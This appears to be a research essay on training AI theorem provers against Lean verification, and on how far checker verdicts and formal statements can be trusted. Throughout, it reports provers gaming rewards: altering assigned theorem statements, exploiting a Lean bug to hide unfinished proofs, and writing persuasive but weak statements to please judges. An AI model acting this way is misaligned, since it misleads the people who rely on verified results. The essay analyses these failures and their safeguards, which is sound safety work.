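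Guo and colleagues used the preference reward for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. Much of the AlpacaEval increase may be real improvement, since earlier stages had concentrated on reasoning. Still, the results show that a judge can come to prefer a model's answers much more often while the model's mathematics barely changes.

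To see how approval can affect a mathematical prover, let A be a judge's rating of its whole output, from 0 to 1. Developers could combine the verdict V with this rating as a weighted sum, aV + bA, or as a product, V × A. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Output | V | A | Sum with a = 1, b = 1 | Sum with a = 0.4, b = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
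| Correct and oversold | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong and oversold | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under the sum, the wrong output scores 0.9b and the plain correct one scores a + 0.4b, so the wrong one scores higher whenever a is below 0.5b. Under the product, the wrong output scores zero. The oversold correct output scores higher than the plain correct one under both.

Setting a > b stops wrong outputs from beating correct ones under the sum, since A is never more than 1. But this doesn't help when every attempt at a problem fails, which will happen often if the problems are hard. If the judge gives one of four failed attempts 0.9 and the others 0.4, GRPO reinforces the oversold failure as strongly as if it were the only correct proof. The weight b cancels out, so a tiny weight on approval has the same effect as a large one. The product avoids this because all four attempts earn 0 and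 the model learns nothing from them.

But the product can penalize plain writing. If the three outputs in the table form a GRPO group, their average reward under the product is 0.43. The plain correct output gets a reward of 0.4, so its advantage is about −0.09, and training makes it slightly less likely.

Multiplying correctness by approval also lets a prover make up for weaker mathematical ability with higher approval. Its average reward is the share of its outputs that are correct, multiplied by the average approval of the correct ones. A prover that succeeds 90% of the time with an average approval of 0.4 earns 0.36, and so does one that succeeds 45% of the time with an average approval of 0.8. Whether training favors mathematical ability or persuasiveness will presumably depend on which is easier to learn.

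Damani and colleagues tested sums and products experimentally, using resemblance to a set of demonstrations as the second factor instead of approval. They trained another model to distinguish the main model's outputs from the demonstrations, and rewarded the main model for outputs that resembled them. In one task, the main model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code and return the solution with a test file, which it could alter so that any solution would pass. Under the sum, outputs with altered tests could still earn a reward. Under the product, their reward fell towards zero once the other model learned to recognise them. The cheating rate ended at 1%, compared with over 96% when the reward came only from the tests. In the bug-fixing task, it made little difference whether they used a sum or a product.

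This is good evidence that multiplying can be safer than adding when the checker is unreliable, because a low rating from the judge can cancel an undeserved pass. It is weaker evidence about mathematics checked by a sound kernel, where few passes would be undeserved and a low rating would mostly reduce the reward for correct proofs.

### Using approval only to break ties

Tao and colleagues propose HERO, a method that uses a reward model's scores only to rank outputs that received the same verdict. For problems with easily checked answers, wrong outputs earn rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If approval supplied the scores in the invented example, the plain correct output would earn 0.95, the oversold correct one 1.05 and the wrong one −0.05. GRPO would then reinforce both correct outputs, with advantages of +0.60 for the plain one and +0.81 for the oversold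 one. The plain output does much better this way than under the product.

However, if the group contains only the two correct outputs, their advantages become −1 and +1. Narrowing the range of rewards doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales small differences back up. The sum and the product have the same problem in this case. As a prover improves, it will have more problems on which every attempt succeeds, and on those problems only approval will distinguish the outputs. So adding even a little approval to the reward could matter most for the best provers. Developers could avoid this by dropping groups in which every output has the same verdict, or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

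Tao and colleagues want the reward model to have this influence because their checkers, which compare final answers, often reject correct answers that are written in an unusual way. On 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of correct ones. A reward model with a low passing threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A small model trained with HERO, which combines the two signals, averaged 66.3% on two sets of hard-to-check problems, compared with 57.1% when trained with only the checker and 54.6% with only the reward model.

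I doubt that a Lean prover would benefit as much, since the kernel doesn't reject complete, valid proofs because of how someone formatted the answer. Approval can still improve exposition. Kirchner and colleagues trained "honest" provers with rewards under which any correct solution should beat any incorrect one, and a correct solution should earn more if a smaller verifier model found it convincing. They also trained "sneaky" provers to write convincing incorrect solutions, and trained the verifier to catch them. During training, people became more accurate at judging the honest provers' solutions, so these solutions were evidently convincing partly because they were easier to check. However, the honest provers solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, and the sneaky provers' solutions became harder for people to judge.

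In the invented example, I assumed that the difference between 0.4 and 0.9 came from overselling. If it came from a clearer explanation, the arithmetic would be the same but the incentive would be good. The kernel verdict is the same in both cases, so telling them apart depends on the judge.

### The case for formal proof as oversight

Formal proof changes what a training reward encourages. It also changes what people have to read before they trust a result, and this second change is the strongest argument for it.

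Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, starts from a conversation in his lab about AI coding assistants. A colleague worried that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Miranda shares the worry, but thinks it treats checking as a single task, with one human reader facing an avalanche of text. In mathematics, the task splits in two. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short. In Lean, it could look like this:

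```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : Nat) (hn : 2 < n)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The kernel can check any Lean proof of this statement. A person only has to check that these three lines express the theorem: n is greater than 2, the other three numbers are positive, and the equation never holds. Miranda thinks this makes oversight scalable, because the person has little to check however long the proof is.

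This is a strong argument against persuasion in particular. In Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's experiments, an author's name swayed mathematicians only if the argument left them uncertain. A reader can fully check a short statement written in familiar terms, so Miranda's division of labor moves human judgment away from the uncertain cases where persuasion works best.

He applies the same reasoning to a result OpenAI announced in May 2026, in which one of its models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. He says he doesn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He argues that experts won't be able to keep up by reading such arguments as they become more superhuman, and that formalization would leave people with a job they can still do.

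Miranda acknowledges that translating mathematics into Lean is hard, and he calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all". Shallow reading also remains a problem, since a person still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. But he argues that these contain much less to understand than the proof does, and that checking a translation takes far less effort than checking an argument.

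He also makes the far more ambitious claim that most of what people care about, including love, can in principle be expressed mathematically. He offers little support for this beyond the flexibility of probability theory, and the case for verifying mathematics doesn't depend on it.

### The sceptical case

Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, argue that people expect too much from formal verification. People hope, they say, for a signal that a laptop can compute and that protects users from "sycophantic hubris" without anyone having to audit every output. Their title adapts the old joke about statistics because they think proofs, like statistics, can be true and still mislead.

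They tell the story of an unnamed computer scientist who was convinced that he had solved a major mathematics problem, because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors. He made bets on it, and the time to settle them ran out before he had a finished proof. Dougherty and von Hippel explain that a few errors in a proof are much worse news than a few errors in a program. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing what the program does, but nobody can repair a proof by changing the theorem. (They say that this is the received wisdom in their field, without hard data behind it.)

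It's a good story about overconfidence, but I think it supports using kernel verdicts as rewards. The kernel never accepted the finished theorem, so a verdict-based reward would have been 0. He misled himself by treating an almost complete proof as almost a success.

Their more serious objections concern the last two premises. A formal proof may not prove what its reader thinks it proves, and proof assistants contain bugs and backdoors that a prover could exploit. Proof engineers have long known about these risks and manage them partly by reading a colleague's suspicious code carefully. Dougherty and von Hippel argue that AI changes the situation because a proof's author may now be a system that tends to reward hack. If a weakness lets such a system earn a reward with less work, training can teach it to use that weakness repeatedly.

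They also challenge the idea that the human's part of the job is short, mostly with examples from software. To prove that a controller keeps a nuclear reactor safe, someone has to decide how much of the compiler, the chip and the reactor's physics to include in the statement. Including more makes the guarantee more specific but the statement much longer, until reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the original code.

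This seems to me the main point on which Miranda disagrees with Dougherty and von Hippel, though he agrees that people must check the statement. His argument is most convincing for theorems like Fermat's, whose statements are short and use only familiar concepts, and theirs is most convincing for complicated physical and software systems. Research mathematics is in between, because a short theorem may depend on long new definitions.

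Their objections don't show that formal verification is worse than other forms of oversight. They say they can't yet think of a case in which an obscure bug in a proof assistant encouraged someone's overconfidence, although they expect such cases to become more likely. They work on formal verification for AI security themselves, and they think progress can come from better ways of writing and validating specifications, more robust proof checkers and stronger AI provers.

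One commenter on their essay accepts that proof assistants aren't robust against adversaries, but argues that they are much closer to it than anything else one could train an AI against. The commenter blames Lean's weaknesses on its developers' priorities rather than a fundamental difficulty. In the meantime, the commenter reviews AI-written Lean code by hand and writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are random. This seems wise, because a person may accidentally write a statement that is too easy to prove but isn't rewarded for doing so. If the prover writes the statement and its reward depends on proving it, training will favor such mistakes.

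## How far the checker's verdict can be trusted

A prover can earn an undeserved reward if Lean, or the code around it, reports a pass when the prover hasn't proved the intended theorem. Such a false pass comes from a fault in the software or a check that nobody thought to run. Tone and layout, which can sway a grader, play no part in it.

A false pass from the checker can also persuade people, because they hear about the result. "Lean verified it" is normally excellent evidence, so readers have good reason to stop looking for errors. A false pass therefore gives a flawed proof credibility that confident prose couldn't. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) observed that people outside mathematics, some of them cranks, were starting to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow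 described one type of adversary as an AI model that isn't malicious but is good at both "smooth talking" and exploiting subtle bugs.

The more often flawed proofs pass, the less a pass should count. Suppose that one in 10,000 claimed proofs of a famous conjecture is correct, and that correct proofs always pass. If the checking process also passes one flawed proof in 1,000, a claimed proof that passes has only about a 9% chance of being correct. If it passes one flawed proof in a million, the chance is 99%. Training a prover against the checking process can raise the false-pass rate, because the prover is rewarded for each false pass.

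### What provers did when Lean supplied the reward

In *GAR*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models together. One combined pairs of existing problems into harder ones, which a translation model then wrote in Lean. The other, the prover, wrote 16 proofs for each new problem, and Lean checked them. The prover often changed the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean's kernel can correctly accept such a proof, because it is a valid proof of the changed theorem rather than the assigned one.

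When Wang and colleagues trained a prover without a penalty for altering the statement it was given to prove, the share of proofs with an altered statement rose from 42.9% at the start to 74.1% by the fourth step. The prover evidently altered statements before this training began, and the reward made it do so more often.

Some of these changes may have been sensible, because the prover was given the English problem as well as the Lean version, and a translation can be wrong. Wang and colleagues think the changes come from an ability to self-correct, which they didn't want to suppress with a ban. They chose a soft penalty instead, in which an unaltered proof scores 1 and an altered one scores 0.5.

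The GRPO formula weakens this penalty considerably. Suppose failed attempts earn 0 and only one of the 16 proofs passes. Its advantage is +3.87 whether it earns 1 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. If one unaltered and one altered proof pass, their advantages are +3.44 and +1.54, so training favors the unaltered proof but still makes the altered one more likely. The penalty can therefore help only when the prover also finds an unaltered proof of the same problem.

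*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a stricter approach. It lists several ways a model can earn its reward dishonestly with a proof that Lean accepts. The proof may not match the meaning of the set statement, may change the theorem's conditions, or may rely on axioms that the model invented. The team therefore wrote a program that breaks the set statement and the submitted code into their grammatical parts and requires the theorem to match exactly. Blocking these exploits evidently didn't prevent the 560-billion-parameter model from learning to prove theorems, since it proved 97.1% of the problems in MiniF2F-Test, a standard set of mostly competition problems, with 72 attempts per problem.

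Meituan's model also learned to translate English problems into formal statements. Lean can check that such a statement is well formed, but not that it keeps the problem's meaning, so the team used a language model to filter out statements that didn't. The one step that requires comparing English with Lean therefore still depended on an AI judge.

The best-known case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from the company that built DeepSeekMath-V2. In April 2025, a forum user noticed that some of its published proofs were false. Niels Voss recounts in Rute's discussion that these proofs relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0. Lean normally warns the user about an unfinished step, but this version sometimes left one in a proof without warning. The command `#print axioms` would still have revealed the gap by listing it as `sorryAx`.

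Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran this check on every proof that compiled in their experiments. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 again produced proofs that compiled and contained no visible `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`. The numbers below show how many proofs they had to remove.

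| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Attempts guided by a search procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

They don't claim that the search caused the higher numbers. But even a few false passes can distort a comparison on a benchmark this hard. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a prover of similar size, solved only 18 of the 659 problems with 32 independent attempts at each, and 26 with the search.

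### Faults in the kernel and faults around it

None of these cases required the kernel to accept an invalid step. The developers needed to know whether the prover had proved the assigned theorem from the standard axioms. Checking only that a file compiles, and perhaps that it doesn't contain the word `sorry`, is not enough to establish this.

Bugs in tactics and other code outside the kernel usually do little harm, because the kernel still checks the resulting term. They become dangerous when a training program relies on the warnings this code prints instead of checking what the kernel received.

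A fault in the kernel would be much worse. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so if the kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction, a prover could "prove" every theorem in the training set. According to Voss's history, Carneiro found such a fault in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, the independent checker, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

Some proofs also rely on an optional feature that makes Lean trust the results of compiled programs. The compiler then has to be correct too, and people have used compiler bugs to prove false statements this way. The AI company Harmonic used this feature in the proofs it announced for the 2025 IMO. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that each was fine.

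Rute thought in December 2025 that deliberate exploitation of Lean was still rare, and that most cranks couldn't even get their code to compile. This is less reassuring about trained provers than about people, because a person who finds a flaw in Lean can report it, while a reward-trained prover will tend to exploit it again on the next problem.

### How the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to list the axioms a proof uses with Lean's `#print axioms` command. This catches unfinished proofs, invented axioms and proofs that assume their conclusion. However, the command runs in the same Lean session as the author's code. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files. In September 2023, Jannis Limperg demonstrated the problem by constructing a proof of a falsehood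 that `#print axioms` didn't flag.

Users can prevent a proof's author from tampering with the checker by exporting the finished proof. The export lists the definitions, statements and proof terms as data, so a separate checker can examine them without running any of the author's code. A bug in that checker could still let an invalid proof through.

Independent kernels reduce that risk. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. One way to examine this claim is the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site that in late November 2026 listed 36 checkers and tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel got all of these right. Nine other checkers each accepted between one and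 six invalid proofs.

The mistakes also overlap, since six of those nine checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Different programmers can misunderstand the same difficult rule, and some may borrow from each other's designs. Agreement between two kernels is valuable evidence, but one can't multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

None of these checks confirms that the prover proved the right theorem. Comparator, a program from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, adds that check to the others. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, it takes two files. A trusted person writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The person or system claiming the proof supplies a solution file.

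Comparator first builds and exports both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what their code can change. It then compares the theorem in the two exports, including every definition that the statement uses. In the example from De Moura's talk, this comparison would catch a solution that changed `large` from 38 to 50 but left the line `37 < large` as it was. Comparator then confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the solution through the official kernel. Users can add nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, so that an invalid proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

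The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and at least one of the kernels in use is correct. The user must also not have run the solution beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge.

Comparator's guarantee is weaker if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to an answer of the solver's choice. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a solver could answer with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself, which Comparator would accept. Reservoir therefore advises an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies definitions.

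SafeVerify, a predecessor of Comparator, also compares a solution with a trusted specification. According to Reservoir, the official PutnamBench leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions. Rute opened his discussion eleven months before the Lean community had to check a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. At the time, he thought Comparator was in beta at best and didn't know whether anyone used it. He asked the community to test it thoroughly, publish clear guidance for people who claim important proofs, and agree on how to specify the target theorems.

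### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are well understood and are called trivial. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He released a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

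Mint (2026) quotes his note: "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line". The announcement also came as Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut. A reader judging the proof from the announcement would have had many reasons to be impressed and some to be suspicious, but none of them could affect a kernel's verdict.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof a day later, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that they checked how the problem was formulated, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem proved was the expected one, and whether the proof was valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. The table combines both sets of checks, as reported in Head Topics and in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com.

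| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the whole library | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors | Missing or broken code |
| Compare the theorems with their targets | Two independent tools matched all five main theorems | Altered statements or definitions |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | Hidden gaps, or assuming the hypothesis |
| Run independent checkers on the full export | nanoda and con-leche accepted it | Tampering by the source code, and bugs specific to the official kernel |
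| Check each module with lean4lean | All modules passed | An error that only the other checkers miss |

Compilation is the weakest of these checks, because the problematic outputs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also compiled. It still confirms that the release is complete. Dozens of people repeated it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic's computers or a single volunteer's.

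The comparison addresses the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues saw in training. It showed that the library proves Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. An altered statement with the same name would have failed the comparison. The axiom list rules out the kind of hidden gap found in the DeepSeek proofs.

nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the export, and con-leche took just over three. lean4lean initially stopped on five modules because they exceeded its limit on computation, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Reaching the limit meant only that lean4lean hadn't finished, so this wasn't evidence of an error.

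con-leche adds a different type of assurance. Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This is much stronger than passing a set of tests. It isn't absolute, since Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency. A soundness proof for such a system therefore has to assume something more, and the computer running the checker has to work properly too. In the Kernel Arena, con-leche declined to judge a few proofs but gave no wrong verdicts.

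Some checks were still running when these results came out. *Гипотеза Римана* notes that on 22 November the official kernel hadn't finished rechecking the full export, and that an end-to-end check was also incomplete. unwire.hk describes the kernel's replay of the individual modules as complete. These reports are compatible because replaying modules separately is different from checking the whole export in one run. The unfinished run mattered less because nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the same export, but the meaning of "verified" still varied slightly with the date.

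According to Head Topics, Sutherland also tested whether other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis follow from the theorem. This is a useful check on the formal statement because, if someone had accidentally written a much weaker theorem in Mathlib, these familiar consequences should be difficult or impossible to derive.

Together, these checks make a mistake in the logic very unlikely. A false pass would require an error that got past several kernels, including one with a soundness proof, or a fault in Mathlib's statement that many specialists had missed. Hindustan Times notes that no human could digest the 17 million lines. Confidence in the proof therefore had to depend almost entirely on the machine checks.

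### Why this proof was unusually easy to certify

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in Mathlib about 20 months before the proof. In the December 2025 discussion, Elliot Glazer used the Riemann Hypothesis as his example of a problem that someone might claim to have solved, and said he thought people had thoroughly scrutinized the Lean version by then. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement to be proved, so they had no opportunity to make it easier.

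The size of the proof was much less of a problem because the final theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. A proof with 17 million lines presumably contains many new definitions, and some could have misleading names or fail to capture the concepts they appear to describe. That wouldn't invalidate the theorem, because the kernel checks every step from the new material to the final statement. Reviewers could ignore the intended meaning of the intermediate definitions and concentrate on a short statement whose terms other mathematicians had already reviewed.

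If Alpöge had announced a theorem about objects that he and Claude had invented, all the kernels could have returned the same verdicts, and the list of axioms could have been just as clean. But somebody would have had to write the trusted challenge file that Comparator needs after seeing the claim. The reviewers would then have had to understand the new definitions, because the final statement would have depended on them.

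The problem's fame also helped, because everyone knew what the theorem was supposed to say and dozens of people were willing to spend their weekend checking it. The announcement still needed some care in its wording. The library also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. Menow warns that this doesn't settle the hypothesis for every type of L-function, so calling it a proof of all generalized versions would overstate the result.

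Certification also didn't bring full institutional acceptance. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. According to unwire.hk, the prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. At that point, mathematicians had no readable account of the complete argument.

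Most theorems don't already have a trusted formal statement or a crowd of volunteers. In Rute's discussion, Chow thought it was considerably easier to set standards for Lean proofs of well-known conjectures than for an obscure lemma in a preprint. An average referee would struggle to confirm that the lemma's Lean statement matches the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful.

The Lean FRO is building a registry called Palomar that could help with the obscure cases. For each claim, Palomar keeps a fixed version of the source code and runs the proof through Lean. Readers can see what was proved, which libraries it relies on and what reviewers wrote about it. Because the version is fixed, an author cannot change the theorem after the check, and readers can compare the published statement with the claim in the paper.

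## Whether the formal statement is the claim being made

The reviewers of the Riemann Hypothesis proof could mostly assume that the formal statement was faithful, meaning that it matched the informal claim. Most formal statements have had far less scrutiny, and sometimes the system that wrote the proof also wrote the statement.

No kernel can certify that a formal statement is faithful to the informal claim, because the kernel never receives the informal claim. If someone translated the claim into Lean so that a program could compare the two formal statements, they would still have to ask whether the translation was faithful.

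Lean can at least compare two formal statements by checking proofs that each implies the other. But any two proved theorems trivially imply each other, so by this test Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. When Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind to compare translations in *Beyond Compilation*, they also required each proof to use the statement it started from. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes translation into Lean as a specification task and keeps the review of a statement's meaning separate from the kernel's check.

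### How a valid proof can miss its target

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, as with 3 and 5 or 11 and 13. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it for well over a century. Here is a short Lean proof of something that resembles it:

```lean
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun _ => ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
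```

The formal statement is that for every natural number n there is a prime p such that p + 2 is prime. Nothing connects p to n, so the proof can use p = 3 every time. The statement therefore doesn't express that there are infinitely many twin primes, though it sounds as if it does. Adding the condition `n < p` would turn it into the real conjecture, which requires a pair beyond every n. The kernel would correctly accept the short proof for the original statement and reject it for the corrected one.

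Voss (2025) found the same mistake in a Lean translation that he discussed on the Lean forum. The English problem said that for any real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². The Lean version asked for a pair for every n but allowed the same pair each time. (The English version was also false, since no positive fraction comes that close to −2.)

A missing condition can also make a statement false. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of research problems written in Lean. The collection includes the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about which spaces are really spheres. An audit in *h1* (2026) found that the formal version left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Topologists normally take this condition for granted.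 Without it, the statement also covers some very strange spaces and has a counterexample. A prover could have refuted that version and appeared to settle the conjecture.

If nothing satisfies a theorem's hypotheses, any conclusion follows from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerned an infinite repeating word whose smallest period is N. The Lean translation also ruled out 0 as a period, but every word matches itself when shifted by 0 letters. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a model proved the theorem by deriving the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics.

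Other errors arise because the English statement is incomplete. Mathematicians often leave out conditions that exclude trivial cases, because their readers will supply them, but in Lean every condition must be written out. *Formal Conjectures* separates translation errors, where the English was accurate and explicit, from cases where the English was accurate but lacked detail. When detail is missing, the translator has to choose a reading, and some readings are much easier to prove than others.

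Even a careful reader of the Lean code may not see exactly what the kernel checked. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar meaning, and it fills in details that the code omits. Zhang and colleagues describe a translation by Claude Opus 5.5 that was supposed to count the essentially different ways of making a set of n elements into a group by choosing a rule for multiplying them. Lean silently used the set's default multiplication in every comparison, so the count was always 1. An author can make this mistake without noticing, or could deliberately define notation that makes a weak theorem look like a famous one. Comparator checks the exported terms, so the way they are displayed doesn't affect it, but the person who writes the trusted version still reads the displayed text and can be misled by it.

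### 700 Erdős problems

The best evidence on how often a correct proof answers the wrong question comes from proofs in English. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in English, and its own AI verifier checks them in English. It returned 212 answers that the verifier marked as potentially correct.

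Human mathematicians then went through them. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues count four of those 13 as apparently new. Two were complete solutions, and two each solved one part of a multi-part problem. The other nine already had answers in the literature. Aletheia identified the published solution in five of these cases and seems to have found a solution independently in the other four. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine but fell as people found earlier work.

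Most of the 50 misses came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it would, for instance, confuse two operations that are both called "convolution". Other problems contained copying errors or omissions that made them too easy. In one case, the site had accurately copied a problem from a paper in which Erdős misstated it, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

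These results also apply to Lean because the misreading happens before the proof begins. A kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments. It would also have settled a dispute among the graders of problem 1051, four of whom accepted an appeal to "standard comparison theorems" that a fifth considered too loose. But if someone had formalized each problem in Lean as Aletheia interpreted it, the 50 misdirected proofs would presumably have passed once Aletheia had written them out in full. Perfect checking would have raised the share of useful answers from 6.5% to 21%, but about four out of five verified proofs would still have answered the wrong question.

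Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that formal verification can't help with this. Writing the statement in Lean would have required choosing between the two kinds of convolution. Someone who knew the site's conventions could then have spotted the wrong choice, but only by checking the formal statement.

The proportion of misses was so high partly because of selection. Suppose that 5% of problem statements have a flaw that makes them easy, and that a prover solves 80% of those but only 1% of the others. About 81% of its valid proofs will then be irrelevant to the intended problems, even though 95% of the statements are faithful.

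### Erdős problem 728

Something similar happened soon afterwards with a proof that Lean did check. Problem 728 concerns positive integers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. Without further restrictions, the problem is too easy, because setting a = n makes both products n!·b! and the gap equal to b, which can be as large as you like. The website's wording was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended.

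In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. Harmonic's prover Aristotle had produced it from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem. People on the website's forum discussed whether it was the right version and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version the forum had by then identified as the intended one. The answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof. It shows that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many examples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n. The upper limit on a rules out the trick with a = n.

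Nothing in Sothanaphan's account suggests that anyone tried to overstate what the first theorem showed. Both proofs were valid, and only people who knew the background could tell that one answered the question and the other might not. The forum also decided what had to be proved before Aristotle produced the second proof, so the AI systems had less room to choose a convenient reading.

### Who writes the formal statement

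When the prover writes its own statement and its reward depends only on the kernel verdict, it earns the most reward by choosing the statement that is easiest to prove. It gains nothing by making that statement look strong, because nobody reads it. A developer would soon notice that the prover was proving trivialities, and would probably add a judge to check that each statement matches the original problem.

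Rewarding the prover for the judge's approval gives it an incentive to persuade. Suppose the prover can prove the faithful statement in 2% of attempts and a weaker one in 90%, and a good judge accepts 90% of faithful statements and only 10% of weak ones. If the prover earns a reward of 1 only when the kernel accepts the proof and the judge accepts the statement, attempting the faithful statement earns 0.018 on average and attempting the weak one earns 0.09, five times as much. Anything that helps the weak statement get past the judge, such as an impressive name or a reassuring comment, increases its average reward further. The kernel does not discourage this, because the weak theorem is true.

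A separate translation model has less incentive to weaken a statement if its reward doesn't depend on whether the prover succeeds. AlphaProof's translator made many mistakes, but they could make a problem harder as well as easier. If developers reward the translator based on a judge's ratings, training could favor a plausible but wrong translation when the right one is difficult to write. Rewarding it for statements that the prover can prove would bring back the incentive to weaken them.

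Pressure to produce code that compiles can also distort a statement's meaning. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The feedback raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but many of the repaired translations compiled without preserving the original meaning.

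With all its tools, including search, the system compiled 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Three human reviewers examined every rejected translation that compiled, and a majority agreed with the judges on 54 of the 67.

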